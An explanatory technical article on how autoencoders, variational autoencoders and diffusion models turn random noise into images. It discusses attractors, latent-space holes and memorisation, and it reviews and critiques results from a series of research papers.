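An attractor is a fixed point to which all sufficiently close inputs converge under repeated passes. Its basin of attraction is the set of all inputs that converge to it. A fixed point is an attractor if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there have absolute value below 1, and it is not an attractor if any eigenvalue has absolute value above 1. The linear network has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along x, so a dim copy of x never brightens.

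Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized neural networks implement associative memory*, solve a small nonlinear case exactly. The network has one hidden layer of two sigmoid units and trains on one image x, scaled so that |x| = 1. After training, its output for any input z is

f(z) = 2u φ(v x·z) x, with u ≈ 0.697 and v ≈ 0.929,

where x·z measures how much of x the input contains. The Jacobian at x has one nonzero eigenvalue, about 0.263, so x is an attractor. Noise that contains none of x at all, with x·z = 0, gives the following sequence.

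| Passes through the network | Brightness of the copy of x | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Once the output is close to x, each pass multiplies its distance from x by about 0.263, the eigenvalue. Getting within 10⁻⁸ of x takes 14 passes, but would take around 1,700 if the eigenvalue were 0.99. Every input to this network ends at x, even one that contains a large negative multiple of x, because x is the only fixed point.

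A network can fit the training image perfectly without pulling nearby inputs toward it. With v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19, the same two-unit network still returns x when given x, but the eigenvalue is −1.76, so nearby inputs move away. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that infinitely many such solutions exist, so the attractor depends on training as well as architecture. Their exact solution for the trained network assumes an extremely small learning rate and unusual starting weights that are already aligned with x and equal across hidden units.

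A longer preprint of the work, *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* (2019), gives an example in which a wider network attracts inputs near the training image more strongly. With the function e²ᶻ in place of the sigmoid, the eigenvalue is 0.6 for one hidden unit, 0.28 for two and 0.16 for three. The preprint is wrong to say that this network has no fixed point except the training image. With one hidden unit, the brightness c of the copy becomes e^(0.6(c − 1)) after each pass, which gives a second fixed point near c = 2.58. Inputs that contain more of x than that grow without limit. Noise may start outside the training image's basin of attraction, in which case it does not converge to that image.

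### Five hundred stored photographs

The main experiment in the 2020 paper used 500 photographs from ImageNet-64, a set of natural images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The autoencoder was fully connected, with a depth of 10 and 1,024 units per layer. It had no narrow bottleneck, since each hidden layer had more units than there were training images. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained it until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸, then computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues at every training photograph. Every eigenvalue had an absolute value below 1, so the network had stored all 500 photographs as attractors.

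They also looked for spurious attractors, which match no training image. They ran the network repeatedly from 40,000 unseen ImageNet photographs, 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise with variance 4. They counted a run as having reached a training photograph if the final distance was below 10⁻⁷, and they found no spurious attractors. This is much stronger evidence about noise than the single-image result, because there were 500 training photographs and each run still ended at one of them rather than at a blend.

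Recovering the right image from a damaged version is a harder test. The team covered parts of the training photographs with uniform noise or coloured squares, and counted an image as recovered only if repeated passes through the autoencoder led back to the original. With half the image corrupted, the share recovered was still well above the 0.2 percent expected from choosing at random among 500 images. Some damaged photographs led to a different training photograph with similar content, because the damage had moved them into its basin of attraction.

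#### Which photograph does the noise become?

The paper conjectures that, in high dimensions, each basin may be close to the set of inputs nearest to its training image. It bases this on the 500 photographs, for which the network's recovery rate closely matched that of a program that picks the nearest training image. In a two-dimensional example with six training points, however, some inputs converged to a training point that was not the nearest.

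If this held for static, most noise images of one kind would end at very few photographs. As in the MNIST experiment, the images of static are scattered around one flat grey image, and in thousands of dimensions the scatter has little effect on which photograph is nearest. The nearest photograph would usually be the one closest to flat grey or, for Gaussian noise with mean 0, the one closest to the zero image, which is all black on a 0-to-1 scale. Counting how many noise images end at each photograph would test this.

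A different training seed might also change which picture the static becomes. The preprint lists a single seed, 3072, for the 500-image network. Two networks trained with different seeds could both store all 500 photographs but have different borders between basins, so each could turn the same static into a different picture.

#### Effects of size, architecture and optimiser

Other networks stored 2,000 MNIST digits and 1,000 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks stored more. In a test with 100 MNIST digits, storing 99 of them took a depth of 31 and a width of 512. Adding depth and width lowered the largest eigenvalue at the typical training image, so larger networks pulled inputs more strongly towards their training images, even though they could also have fitted those images in many more erratic ways.

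The earlier paper had already shown an effect of depth. Its 7-layer autoencoder, trained on 100 digits, needed repeated passes to turn new images into one of the training digits, while its 14-layer autoencoder, trained on 20 digits, needed only one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues offer a proof that any sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network stores its training examples, but the proof assumes that the hidden layer's responses to different training images are orthogonal. Because ReLU responses are never negative, they are orthogonal only if no hidden unit responds to more than one image, which almost never happens in a wide layer with random weights.

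To see whether the training method mattered, the 2020 paper trained networks on 100 black-and-white CIFAR-10 images using six nonlinear functions, five optimisers and five ranges of starting weights, combining each function with every optimiser and with every range. Attractors appeared in every combination that reached a low enough loss within a million epochs. Some networks also had spurious attractors, so the clean result for 500 photographs does not always hold. Convolutional networks also stored images when their hidden units took input from the whole image. A U-Net trained on ten CIFAR-10 images had a largest eigenvalue between 0.02 and 0.21 at each image.

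The same mechanism can store a sequence if the network is trained to output the next image from each one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*, with the last frame leading back to the first. Applying the network repeatedly, starting from random noise, reproduced the whole sequence in order. Sequences are easier to store than separate images. A network with one hidden layer of 512 units could store the same 100 MNIST digits as one long cycle. A cycle's stability depends on the combined effect of all its steps, so a strong pull at some steps can make up for a weak one at others.

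### When very wide sigmoid networks store their examples

The exact solution above covers one training image and special starting weights. Jiang and Pehlevan (2020), in *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, study random starting weights and several images by letting the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In that limit each weight hardly moves during training, and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel Θ, determines what the network learns. For one training image x₁, the trained output is

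f(z) = f₀(z) + [Θ(z, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁)] (x₁ − f₀(x₁)),

where f₀ is the untrained network. Training corrects the output at x₁ and applies the same correction to any other input in proportion to its similarity.

In a deep sigmoid network, all inputs are nearly equally similar by this measure, so noise receives almost the full correction. The untrained network also gives almost the same output for every input, because each sigmoid layer shrinks the differences between inputs. Together, these make f(z) nearly equal to x₁ even when z is noise. Jiang and Pehlevan use this to explain an earlier finding that fully connected networks trained on one example tend to learn a constant function. The Jacobian stays close to its starting value, which multiplies the length of any vector by at most about one half in a two-layer network and by less in deeper ones, so x₁ is an attractor.

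With several training images, whether they become attractors depends on their norm r, the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. When r is small, the hidden units work in the middle of the sigmoid, where it is almost a straight line, so the whole network is almost linear. A linear map plus a constant that reproduces n images must also reproduce the differences between them. If the images are independent, the Jacobian therefore has at least n − 1 eigenvalues equal to 1, and attractors can fail to form. Consistent with this, in simulations with 10-dimensional inputs, 10, 40 and 70 percent of the eigenvalues were near 1 for 2, 5 and 8 training points, respectively.

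When r is large, the inputs drive the hidden units into the flat ends of the sigmoid. Jiang and Pehlevan show that the Jacobian's largest stretch then falls to one half or less, so every training image becomes an attractor. Their argument assumes a two-layer autoencoder, images of equal norm, and no image that is a multiple of another.

The linear analysis applies when the image norm r is below about twice the square root of the number of inputs, or 56 for MNIST. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, even an entirely white 28 by 28 image has a norm of 28. An infinitely wide two-layer sigmoid network trained on ordinary digits may therefore fail to store them, and Jiang and Pehlevan rescaled their MNIST images to larger norms to find wider basins. Their result also means that experiments with a single training image are a poor guide to networks trained on many.

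### Larger training sets

An autoencoder can store its training images exactly only if it can fit the training set almost perfectly. An MNIST autoencoder with at most 20 numbers in its code cannot fit 60,000 digits that closely. Agarwala and colleagues measured eigenvalues that averaged close to 1 on real digits, whereas a network that has stored an image suppresses small changes to it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct new images well and still have stored its training images. The network with 2,000 stored digits had an average error of only 0.0135 on 58,000 new ones after one pass, and its outputs looked like reasonable copies, but repeated passes turned them into training digits. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with (n + 1)d hidden units can store n images of d pixels and still reconstruct new images with an arbitrarily small expected error. Storing the full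 MNIST training set this way would take about 47 million hidden units. The theorem does not show that training would find such a network, and the basins could be tiny, in which case noise inputs would probably fall outside them.

Fumero and colleagues study the range between exact storage and ordinary learning. They start with a code z instead of an image, and z can be random noise. They repeatedly decode the code and encode the result, so z becomes E(D(z)), then E(D(E(D(z)))), and so on. This needs no extra training. The end points are attractors in code space, which the decoder can turn into images.

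The researchers expect attractors because many common training choices, such as weight decay, a short code, and training on noisy or partly masked inputs, keep the Jacobian small. The more these choices shrink the Jacobian, the more inputs should end at the same point.

To test this, Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on CIFAR, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with latent dimensions from 2 to 512. They applied each network repeatedly, starting from its training images, until the codes stopped changing. They then decoded these attractors and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded image and its closest training image. With 2 to 16 latent dimensions, the attractors closely resembled training images and the networks reconstructed new images poorly. With more dimensions, reconstruction improved and the attractors resembled individual training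 images less. The attractors also spanned more directions in image space, as expected if they had become general features that the network combines.

The networks with short codes resembled their training data because they had too little freedom, whereas the 500-photograph network did so because it had a great deal. In a separate test with 128-number codes, Fumero and colleagues reduced the number of training images, and similarity to training images rose again, this time because the networks had few images to fit.

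Their similarity score is weaker evidence of storage than the test in the 2020 paper, which required an almost exact match. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so an ordinary 3 will be close to some training 3 whether or not the network stored that image. With a two-number code, the attractors may be typical digits rather than copies of particular ones.

They support the experiments with a theorem that repeated passes move a code towards regions where the codes of real data are dense. As stated, the theorem applies to hardly any useful network, because it assumes that the map brings all points closer together throughout a convex region containing every fixed point. Such a map can have only one fixed point. The theorem also assumes that the codes of the data are concentrated on the fixed points, so every training image would have the same code.

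### Starting a large pretrained model from noise

The image generator Stable Diffusion includes an autoencoder. The diffusion model that works on the autoencoder's codes is a separate network with its own forms of memorisation. Fumero and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian codes, as many as the autoencoder has latent dimensions, and followed each to an attractor. They used no input images, so any structure in the attractors came from the weights.

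The team tried to approximate the codes of real images as weighted sums of a few attractors, which were not themselves stored pictures that could be looked up. They tested this on 500 images from each of six collections, including satellite and medical images, and the attractors gave lower errors on all six than vectors from a random orthogonal basis. Recognisable reconstructions of ImageNet photographs needed only 5 percent of the attractors, or about 205.

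This is good evidence that noise can reveal something the autoencoder learned about images in general. It is harder to tell how much, because a random basis contains no image structure and is easy to beat. Codes of blurred static, or of simple patterns such as stripes, would have been a stricter comparison.

In a smaller experiment, Fumero and colleagues tracked an MNIST autoencoder with 128-number codes during training. At the start, all the codes they tried led to the same attractor. More attractors appeared as training went on, and those reached from Gaussian noise became more like those reached from real digits. Noise and data had also ended in similar places in the 500-photograph network, but in this experiment the end points were not copies of training images.

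The end point alone is therefore a poor way to tell noise from data. The path is more informative, because a code that starts far from the data passes through regions the training data doesn't cover before it reaches an attractor. Fumero and colleagues averaged the distance between each code on the path and the attractors of the training images. In the MNIST autoencoder, this score separated noise from training digits increasingly well during training.

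They then applied it to a masked autoencoder, a large model that learns to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections: two of scenes, one of textures and one of plants and animals. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ImageNet images, the score wrongly accepted between 26 and 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones. A method based on distance to the nearest training images wrongly accepted between 35 and 100 percent. This comparison is weak evidence for the score, because the distance method averaged over 2,000 neighbours, an unusually large number, and ranked images worse than chance on two of the four collections. The error rate of 26 to 30 percent doesn't depend on that comparison, and it applies to real photographs, which resemble the training data far more than static does.

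## Random codes fed to a decoder, and the effect of latent dimension

A user can skip the encoder and decode a randomly drawn code. With a plain autoencoder, that code may well be unlike any the decoder received in training, because the loss has no term that controls where codes lie.

Multiplying a trained autoencoder's codes by 10 and dividing the decoder's first-layer weights by 10 doesn't change the reconstructions or the loss, but it puts the codes ten times as far from zero. Where the codes lie therefore depends on the starting weights and the course of training, and a code drawn from a standard Gaussian may not fall in the same region.

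### How the odds change with dimension

A wrong guess matters more as codes get longer. If the training codes fill half of the sampling range on each axis, a random code lands among them with probability (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the latent dimension. That is 1/4 when d = 2 and about one in a million when d = 20. Even a good guess fails when the codes are long enough, as the third column shows.

| Latent dimension | Chance of a hit if codes fill 50% of each axis | Chance if codes fill 90% of each axis | Average length of a standard Gaussian code |
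|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 81% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 12% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 38,000 | 10.0 |

Real codes don't fill a neat box, so these figures only illustrate the trend. A decoder may also produce reasonable images from codes somewhat outside the region of its training codes.

The last column shows another effect of dimension. The squared length of a standard Gaussian code is the sum of d squares, each averaging 1, so the length is close to √d. The standard deviation of the length stays near 0.7 however large d gets. At d = 2, 39 percent of draws fall within a distance of 1 from the centre. At d = 100, about 95 percent have lengths between 8.6 and 11.4, and fewer than one in ten trillion has a length below 5. The probability density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that hardly any draws land there.

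Averaging two ordinary codes gives an unusually short one. At d = 100, the midpoint of two independent draws has a length of about 7.1, roughly four standard deviations below the typical length.

### The same decoder with better codes

Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues (2019), in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders*, tested how much of the problem comes from the choice of codes. They trained plain autoencoders, then fitted a single Gaussian to the training codes, matching their mean, spread and correlations. They also fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to these codes and used the same decoder with both distributions.

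They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using the features that an image-recognition network computes. Lower scores are better. On MNIST, codes from the single Gaussian scored 58.73 and codes from the mixture scored 10.66. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the scores were 127.85 and 45.10. The decoder could evidently produce much better images than it did from the single Gaussian's codes. That Gaussian already had the right centre and scale, so a standard Gaussian might well have done worse.

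The most extreme case was an autoencoder with weight decay on the decoder only, which scored 315.15 on MNIST with one Gaussian and 9.36 with ten. Weight decay on the decoder encourages the rescaling described above, because larger codes allow smaller decoder weights. Ghosh and colleagues note that the optimisation is unbounded without a penalty on the size of the codes.

The space between codes was less of a problem. The plain autoencoder scored 17.12 on images decoded from midpoints between the codes of pairs of test digits.

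FID is a rough measure, and small differences in it shouldn't carry much weight. On MNIST, the mixture samples scored better than the plain autoencoder's reconstructions of real test digits (12.95), which were supposed to mark the best achievable quality. The mixture helped much less on CIFAR-10, where it improved the score only from 84.74 to 76.47, compared with 30.52 for reconstructions. A mixture of ten Gaussians is probably too simple to model the codes of varied photographs. Fitting the codes as closely as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a distribution with a spike at each training code would only produce reconstructions of the training images.

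### The penalty in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder tries to settle the location of the codes during training, through the penalty in its loss that pulls them towards a standard Gaussian. For an image whose code has means μⱼ and spreads σⱼ, that penalty is

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the image's code distribution is from the standard Gaussian. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 adds nothing to the sum, but it is pure noise, with no information about the image. Narrowing the spread to 0.1 makes the coordinate informative and adds 1.8 nats.

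The penalty prevents this rescaling. With a standard deviation of 1, moving a coordinate's mean from 1 to 10 raises the penalty from 0.5 to 50 nats. The noise in the codes also helps, because the decoder has to rebuild each image from many nearby codes. Ghosh and colleagues consider this noise a key reason why the decoder varies smoothly.

The penalty also changes the effect of dimension. Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, argue that near its optimum, the network uses only as many precise coordinates as it needs to describe the data manifold. The other coordinates contain standard Gaussian noise, which the decoder learns to ignore. Only the coordinates in use then affect whether a random draw decodes well, so the odds in the table above no longer apply to the full length of the code.

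Experiments in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) fit this account. Variational autoencoders trained with codes of 1,000 and 10,000 dimensions left most of the dimensions unused. Adversarial autoencoders, which replace the per-image penalty with a discriminator that compares codes with Gaussian draws, used nearly all of them. With very long codes, however, the adversarial autoencoders performed poorly on coloured MNIST digits and failed completely on CelebA.

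The training seed still affects which code produces which image. Swapping two code coordinates throughout the network, or reversing the sign of one, leaves the loss unchanged, so a network with 20-number codes has 20! × 2²⁰ equivalent versions. The same random code can therefore produce a 3 from one trained decoder and a 7 from another, even if both are equally good. Average quality depends much less on the seed. Over ten training runs on MNIST, Dai and Wipf's variational autoencoder with a learned noise level had a mean FID of 54.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

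### The mismatch that remains

The penalty applies to each image separately, but whether the decoder can handle a random draw depends on the distribution of codes over the whole training set. This distribution, called the aggregate posterior q(z), is the average of all the images' code distributions. A hole is a region where draws from the standard Gaussian p(z) often fall but draws from q(z) almost never do, so a random draw can land on a code that the decoder never learned to handle.

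Rosca and colleagues use an identity from earlier work by Hoffman and Johnson to split the penalty:

average penalty = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z).

The first term on the right is the mismatch. The second, the mutual information, measures how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The penalty is an upper limit on the mismatch, but it can be positive even when the mismatch is zero. For example, suppose each image's code is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the means of these Gaussians follow a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 0.99. The pooled codes then follow a standard Gaussian, so the mismatch is zero, but the average penalty is 2.3 nats.

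#### How large is it?

For a variational autoencoder with 100-number codes trained on CelebA, Rosca and colleagues report an average penalty of 112.37 nats. A code can at most identify which of the 162,770 images it came from, so the mutual information can't exceed ln 162,770, or 12.0 nats. The mismatch must therefore be at least about 100 nats, and a direct estimate gave 100.3. For coloured MNIST with 50-number codes, the penalty was 23.34 nats and the estimated mismatch was 12.3 nats.

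If the codes evenly covered a share m of the Gaussian and none of the rest, the mismatch would be −ln m. Under this simplification, a mismatch of 12.3 nats means the codes cover about five millionths of the Gaussian, and 100 nats means they cover almost none of it.

These figures overstate the problem for the decoder, because the calculation counts the gaps between individual training codes as part of the mismatch. Even if the codes of all possible faces filled the Gaussian perfectly, the codes of 162,770 of them would leave gaps, and with a penalty of 112 nats the calculation would still return about 100. A decoder can often handle such gaps, just as it handles the codes of new faces.

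Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, give a more useful estimate. They trained a small network to accept or reject Gaussian draws so that the accepted codes would resemble the encoder's. When they fitted it to a finished MNIST model with 50-number codes, the penalty fell from 25.8 to 24.1 nats. The mismatch is therefore at least 1.7 nats, since a better-fitted sampler might have reduced the penalty further. Under the same simplified view, the encoder's codes cover at most about 18 percent of the Gaussian.

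Bauer and Mnih also report that, with no limit on the number of rejections, a version trained together with the autoencoder accepted only 2 in a million draws. The rejected draws would not necessarily all have decoded badly, because scaling down every acceptance probability by the same factor lowers the rate without changing the distribution of accepted codes. Joint training can also move the codes to places where draws from the Gaussian rarely land. With two-number codes, resampling made little difference to the model's score, as one would expect if the holes grow with dimension.

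#### What comes out of the holes

Decoded images are better evidence than any of these totals. Rosca and colleagues drew many Gaussian codes, computed the density of q(z) at each, and decoded the codes where it was lowest. The coloured digits had unusually thick strokes, and the CelebA and CIFAR-10 images had strong white backgrounds. These low-density codes were scattered throughout the Gaussian rather than confined to one region.

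These outputs were odd, but they weren't visual static. Because the training sets contained a few similar images, the team suggested that the holes lie where codes for rare kinds of image would go. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the networks assigned higher probability to the bad samples than to real data, so their probability estimates were a poor way to detect the problem.

Bauer and Mnih found a similar pattern when they ranked 10,000 Gaussian draws by acceptance probability. Draws with a probability near 1 produced clean images, while those below 10⁻¹⁰ produced poor ones.

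Most draws from a variational autoencoder may still be fairly good. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, standard Gaussian codes scored 19.21 on MNIST, barely worse than the 18.26 for reconstructions of test digits. Drawing codes from a fitted mixture instead improved the score only to 17.66. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where random codes scored 106.37 and reconstructions 57.94, and the mixture barely narrowed it. The penalty thus brings the codes much closer to the sampling distribution, but it also makes reconstructions worse. On all three datasets, the plain autoencoder with a fitted mixture scored better than the variational autoencoder with either sampling method.

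### Why training leaves holes

Dai and Wipf trace the mismatch to the balance between the two parts of the loss. Their model learns γ, the variance of the error it expects in each pixel. If the images have D pixels and lie on a manifold of dimension r, then near the optimum the loss contains a term of about ½(D − r) ln γ. For 784-pixel digits on a 10-dimensional manifold, each tenfold reduction in γ lowers the loss by about 890 nats. Correcting a mismatch of 10 or even 100 nats would lower it much less, so training tends to do little to improve the distribution of the codes as long as the decoder can fit the images more precisely.

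The theory assumes an ideal optimum and a single smooth manifold, while real digits probably form separate groups. Still, an experiment by Rosca and colleagues is consistent with it. On CIFAR-10, they replaced a decoder output that can't represent pixels precisely with one that can. Reconstructions improved, and the mismatch rose from 44.7 to 256.7 nats.

Dai and Wipf therefore train a second, much smaller variational autoencoder on the codes of the first. To make an image, the user draws a Gaussian code for the second network, which produces a code for the first decoder. The second network's loss does reward matching the distribution of codes, because the network has no spare pixels to fit more precisely. With 64-number codes, this lowered FID from 54.5 to 12.6 on MNIST and from 60.5 to 44.4 on CelebA, but only from 76.7 to 72.9 on CIFAR-10. Training both networks together removed the benefit,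 as the theory predicts, because the extra weights are then used to fit the images.

Ghosh and colleagues did not find a clear gain from the same method. Their two-stage model scored 18.81 on MNIST, compared with 19.21 for a single stage, but did slightly worse than the single stage on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Their single-stage model was already much better on MNIST than the one that Dai and Wipf improved, so it had less room to improve. A second stage probably helps most when the first reconstructs precisely but leaves its codes badly arranged.

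### What later work changed

Increasing the weight of the penalty doesn't remove the holes. According to *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023), it leads to posterior collapse, in which some coordinates match the Gaussian because they no longer carry information. Longer training doesn't reliably fix the problem either, since *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that both collapse and mismatch can occur at the lowest possible value of the loss.

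Some recent designs act on the pooled codes directly. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) describes models that minimise the mismatch term directly and use an encoder without noise. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) also aims to control the pooled distribution, and describes the codes of ordinary variational autoencoders as "holey". It overstates the problem when it suggests that an encoder can shrink each image's code distribution to a single point under the usual loss. The penalty prevents this by growing without limit as the spread approaches zero. But the paper's main criticism, that a per-image penalty controls the overall distribution only loosely, agrees with the identity above.

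The bigger change is that people sample codes from a second model fitted to the encoder's codes. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) groups the two-stage variational autoencoder with latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, because both use such a model. The second model turns a random draw into a code, and the image decoder receives only that code. If the second model has learned the distribution well, the decoder is less likely to receive arbitrary codes, though it isn't trained to handle them.

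The 2026 paper also proposes testing the decoder by drawing codes from the pooled distribution and checking whether the decoded data is consistent with a held-out set. If it isn't, even a perfect second model could not produce the right images.

### Assigning the noise before training

All these methods let the encoder place the codes and then try to match a sampling distribution to them. *Generative Autoencoding of Dropout Patterns* (Maeda, 2024) reverses the order with a network called the Deciphering Autoencoder. Each training image gets a fixed random pattern before training begins, and the network learns to output the image from that pattern. The encoder turns the pattern into a code and never receives the image as input.

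The pattern determines which channels, or groups of units, stay active in the encoder. One of 128 channels is active at the first level, 4 of 256 at the second and 16 of 512 at the third, which allows about 1.9 × 10⁴⁰ patterns. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, apart from general measures against overfitting such as weight decay. To generate an image, the user draws a new pattern by the same rule.

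On CIFAR-10, fresh patterns gave an FID of 42.73 against the test images, which Maeda considers comparable to DCGAN, an early convolutional adversarial network. This score can't be reliably ranked against the CIFAR-10 scores above. Dai and Wipf warn that different FID programs can give different values, and Maeda trained with a distance based on a recognition network's features, which may improve the FID because it is built on similar features.

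The pairing in the best model was only partly random. Maeda first sorted the training images into 32 clusters and used the first-level channel to indicate the cluster. In a shorter training run, the score was 44.15 with clusters and 48.72 without them, so sorting helped, but the method worked without it. Maeda also shifted the images sideways by random amounts during training and told the decoder the size of the shift. Without this, the final score worsened from 42.73 to 47.69.

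A network could fit every training pair and still output rubbish for any other pattern, so it is surprising that fresh patterns work at all. Maeda writes that the theoretical reason remains unclear. Part of the reason may be that a fresh pattern is a new combination of familiar parts. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so without clustering, each first-level channel is active for about 390 of them, each second-level channel for about 780 and each third-level channel for about 1,560. The network has to make each channel useful for many unrelated images, which limits how separately it can treat each pattern. A large encoder, a small decoder and strong weight decay may also favour a smooth map over a lookup table. Lowering the learning rate caused overfitting on CIFAR-10, though not on CelebA.

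Maeda's paper does not report a search for near copies of training images among the samples. Such a search would matter because a network trained to return a particular image for each pattern could also return stored images for new patterns.

The result shows that a network can learn to produce plausible images from noise even when the noise initially has no relation to the images. The fresh patterns were generated by the same rule as the training patterns, so they are ordinary inputs for the network, although it has almost certainly never received those exact patterns. Maeda did not test patterns that break the rule, such as one with 40 active channels at the third level instead of 16. Success with noise that follows the rule gives little reason to expect a sensible image from noise that doesn't.

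## Diffusion models started from the same noise

Two diffusion models trained on entirely different photographs can turn the same static into almost the same face. Changing the training seed of an MNIST autoencoder, by contrast, was enough to change the character it produced from static. Unlike the MNIST autoencoders, a diffusion model receives this kind of noise throughout its training.

### From static to an image

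Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe diffusion models as simply image denoisers. At each training step, the program picks a training image x, a noise level t and a picture ε of Gaussian noise, and mixes them into

√aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε.

The network predicts ε from the mixture and the noise level, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and real ε. The number aₜ falls from 1, which leaves the image untouched, to 0, which leaves only noise. As long as some of the image remains, predicting the noise also predicts the clean image, because subtracting the noise from the mixture leaves the image.

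Generation starts from random Gaussian noise. The network estimates the noise in the picture, the sampler removes a small part of the estimated noise, and the network runs again on the slightly cleaner picture. The first estimates of the clean image are blurry because many different images are almost equally consistent with the noise. Removing only a little noise at a time lets the network sharpen its estimate in later steps. Some samplers add a little new noise after each step. Deterministic samplers don't, so the starting noise and the network together determine the image.

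The starting static is an ordinary input for the network, but the network's errors can make the intermediate images drift away from the inputs it trained on. In training, these images are real ones with noise added, but during generation they come from the network's own earlier estimates.

### What a perfect denoiser would return

The loss has an exact best answer for any finite training set. The calculation is simplest if the noisy picture is y = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise and σ is its strength. Suppose x is equally likely to be any of the training images x₁, …, xₙ. The squared error is smallest when the denoiser outputs the average of the possible clean images, weighted by how probable each one is given y. By Bayes' rule and the formula for a Gaussian, those weights are

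wᵢ = exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|y − xⱼ|² / 2σ²),

and the ideal denoiser is D(y) = Σ wᵢxᵢ.

For example, a training set might contain two "images" that are single numbers, −1 and 1. If the noisy input is y = 0.5, the weights on −1 and 1 at σ = 1 are 0.27 and 0.73, so the output is 0.46. At σ = 0.3, almost all the weight is on 1, and the output is 0.99997. For these two points, the formula simplifies to D(y) = tanh(y/σ²). A deterministic sampler that uses it ends at the training value with the same sign as its starting value.

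The same thing happens with real images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe a feedback loop in which a training image's weight rises as the picture moves closer to it, which pulls the picture closer still. When images have many pixels, one training image dominates early. For example, two 80 by 80 pictures whose pixels typically differ by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 16 units apart. If noise of strength σ = 1 is added to one of them, it swamps any single pixel, but the ideal denoiser still typically gives the original about 10⁵⁵ times as much weight as the other picture.

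A network that minimized its training loss perfectly would therefore turn every starting noise into a training image. With small training sets, real networks come close to this. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the ideal formula with networks trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and found that both produced very similar images from the same noise. The puzzle with diffusion models is why they ever output anything new, whereas with the autoencoders that stored 500 photographs as attractors, it was why noise turned into a training image.

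### The same noise and two separate sets of faces

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on CelebA faces reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They first removed near-duplicates from the collection, and the two networks in a pair shared no training images. They then started both networks from the same noise.

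| Training faces per network | Output from the same starting noise |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Each network returns a near copy of a face from its own training set |
| 1,000 | Each output resembles a training face but has distorted regions |
| 100,000 | Both networks return nearly the same face, which resembles no training image closely |

The third row is strong evidence that the networks had learned something about faces in general. They had no training photographs in common, so neither could have produced the shared face by copying. When trained on 100,000 faces, each network also removed noise from new faces just as well as from its training faces, at every noise strength.

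For one starting noise, however, the two networks followed similar paths until about halfway, then separated and ended at different faces. Small differences between the networks probably mattered more there because the picture was near a point where it could become either face.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of bedrooms and with a smaller architecture, which had 700,000 parameters instead of 7.6 million. Two networks, each trained on 20,000 bedroom photographs at 32 by 32 pixels, again produced nearly identical images with a deterministic sampler. Larger pictures required more training images, but the number required did not grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

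The networks had trained on noise of every strength from 0 to 1, and generation started at 1. The starting picture still differed from the training pictures, because it had only the average of the data under the noise instead of a face. But starting from it departs from training much less than giving static to an autoencoder trained only on clean digits.

### Agreement between architectures

Models with similar architectures might produce similar outputs because they share some quirk. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, including both convolutional networks and a transformer, with different training methods and deterministic samplers. They started each pair of models from the same 10,000 noise pictures and counted how often a copy-detection network gave the two outputs a similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair exceeded that threshold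 for about 70 percent of the noise pictures. Unlike Kadkhodaie's pairs, these models shared their training data.

When Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the training set, different models produced matching images from the same noise at both the smallest and largest sizes. With the smallest sets, this was because the models had all memorised the same images, but with the largest sets the matching images were new. Kadkhodaie's pairs of networks produced different images when trained on small sets because each network had memorised different faces.

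In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a second diffusion model only on images that the first had generated. The training data did not include the noise that had produced each image, yet the two models generated matching images from 80 percent of starting noises.

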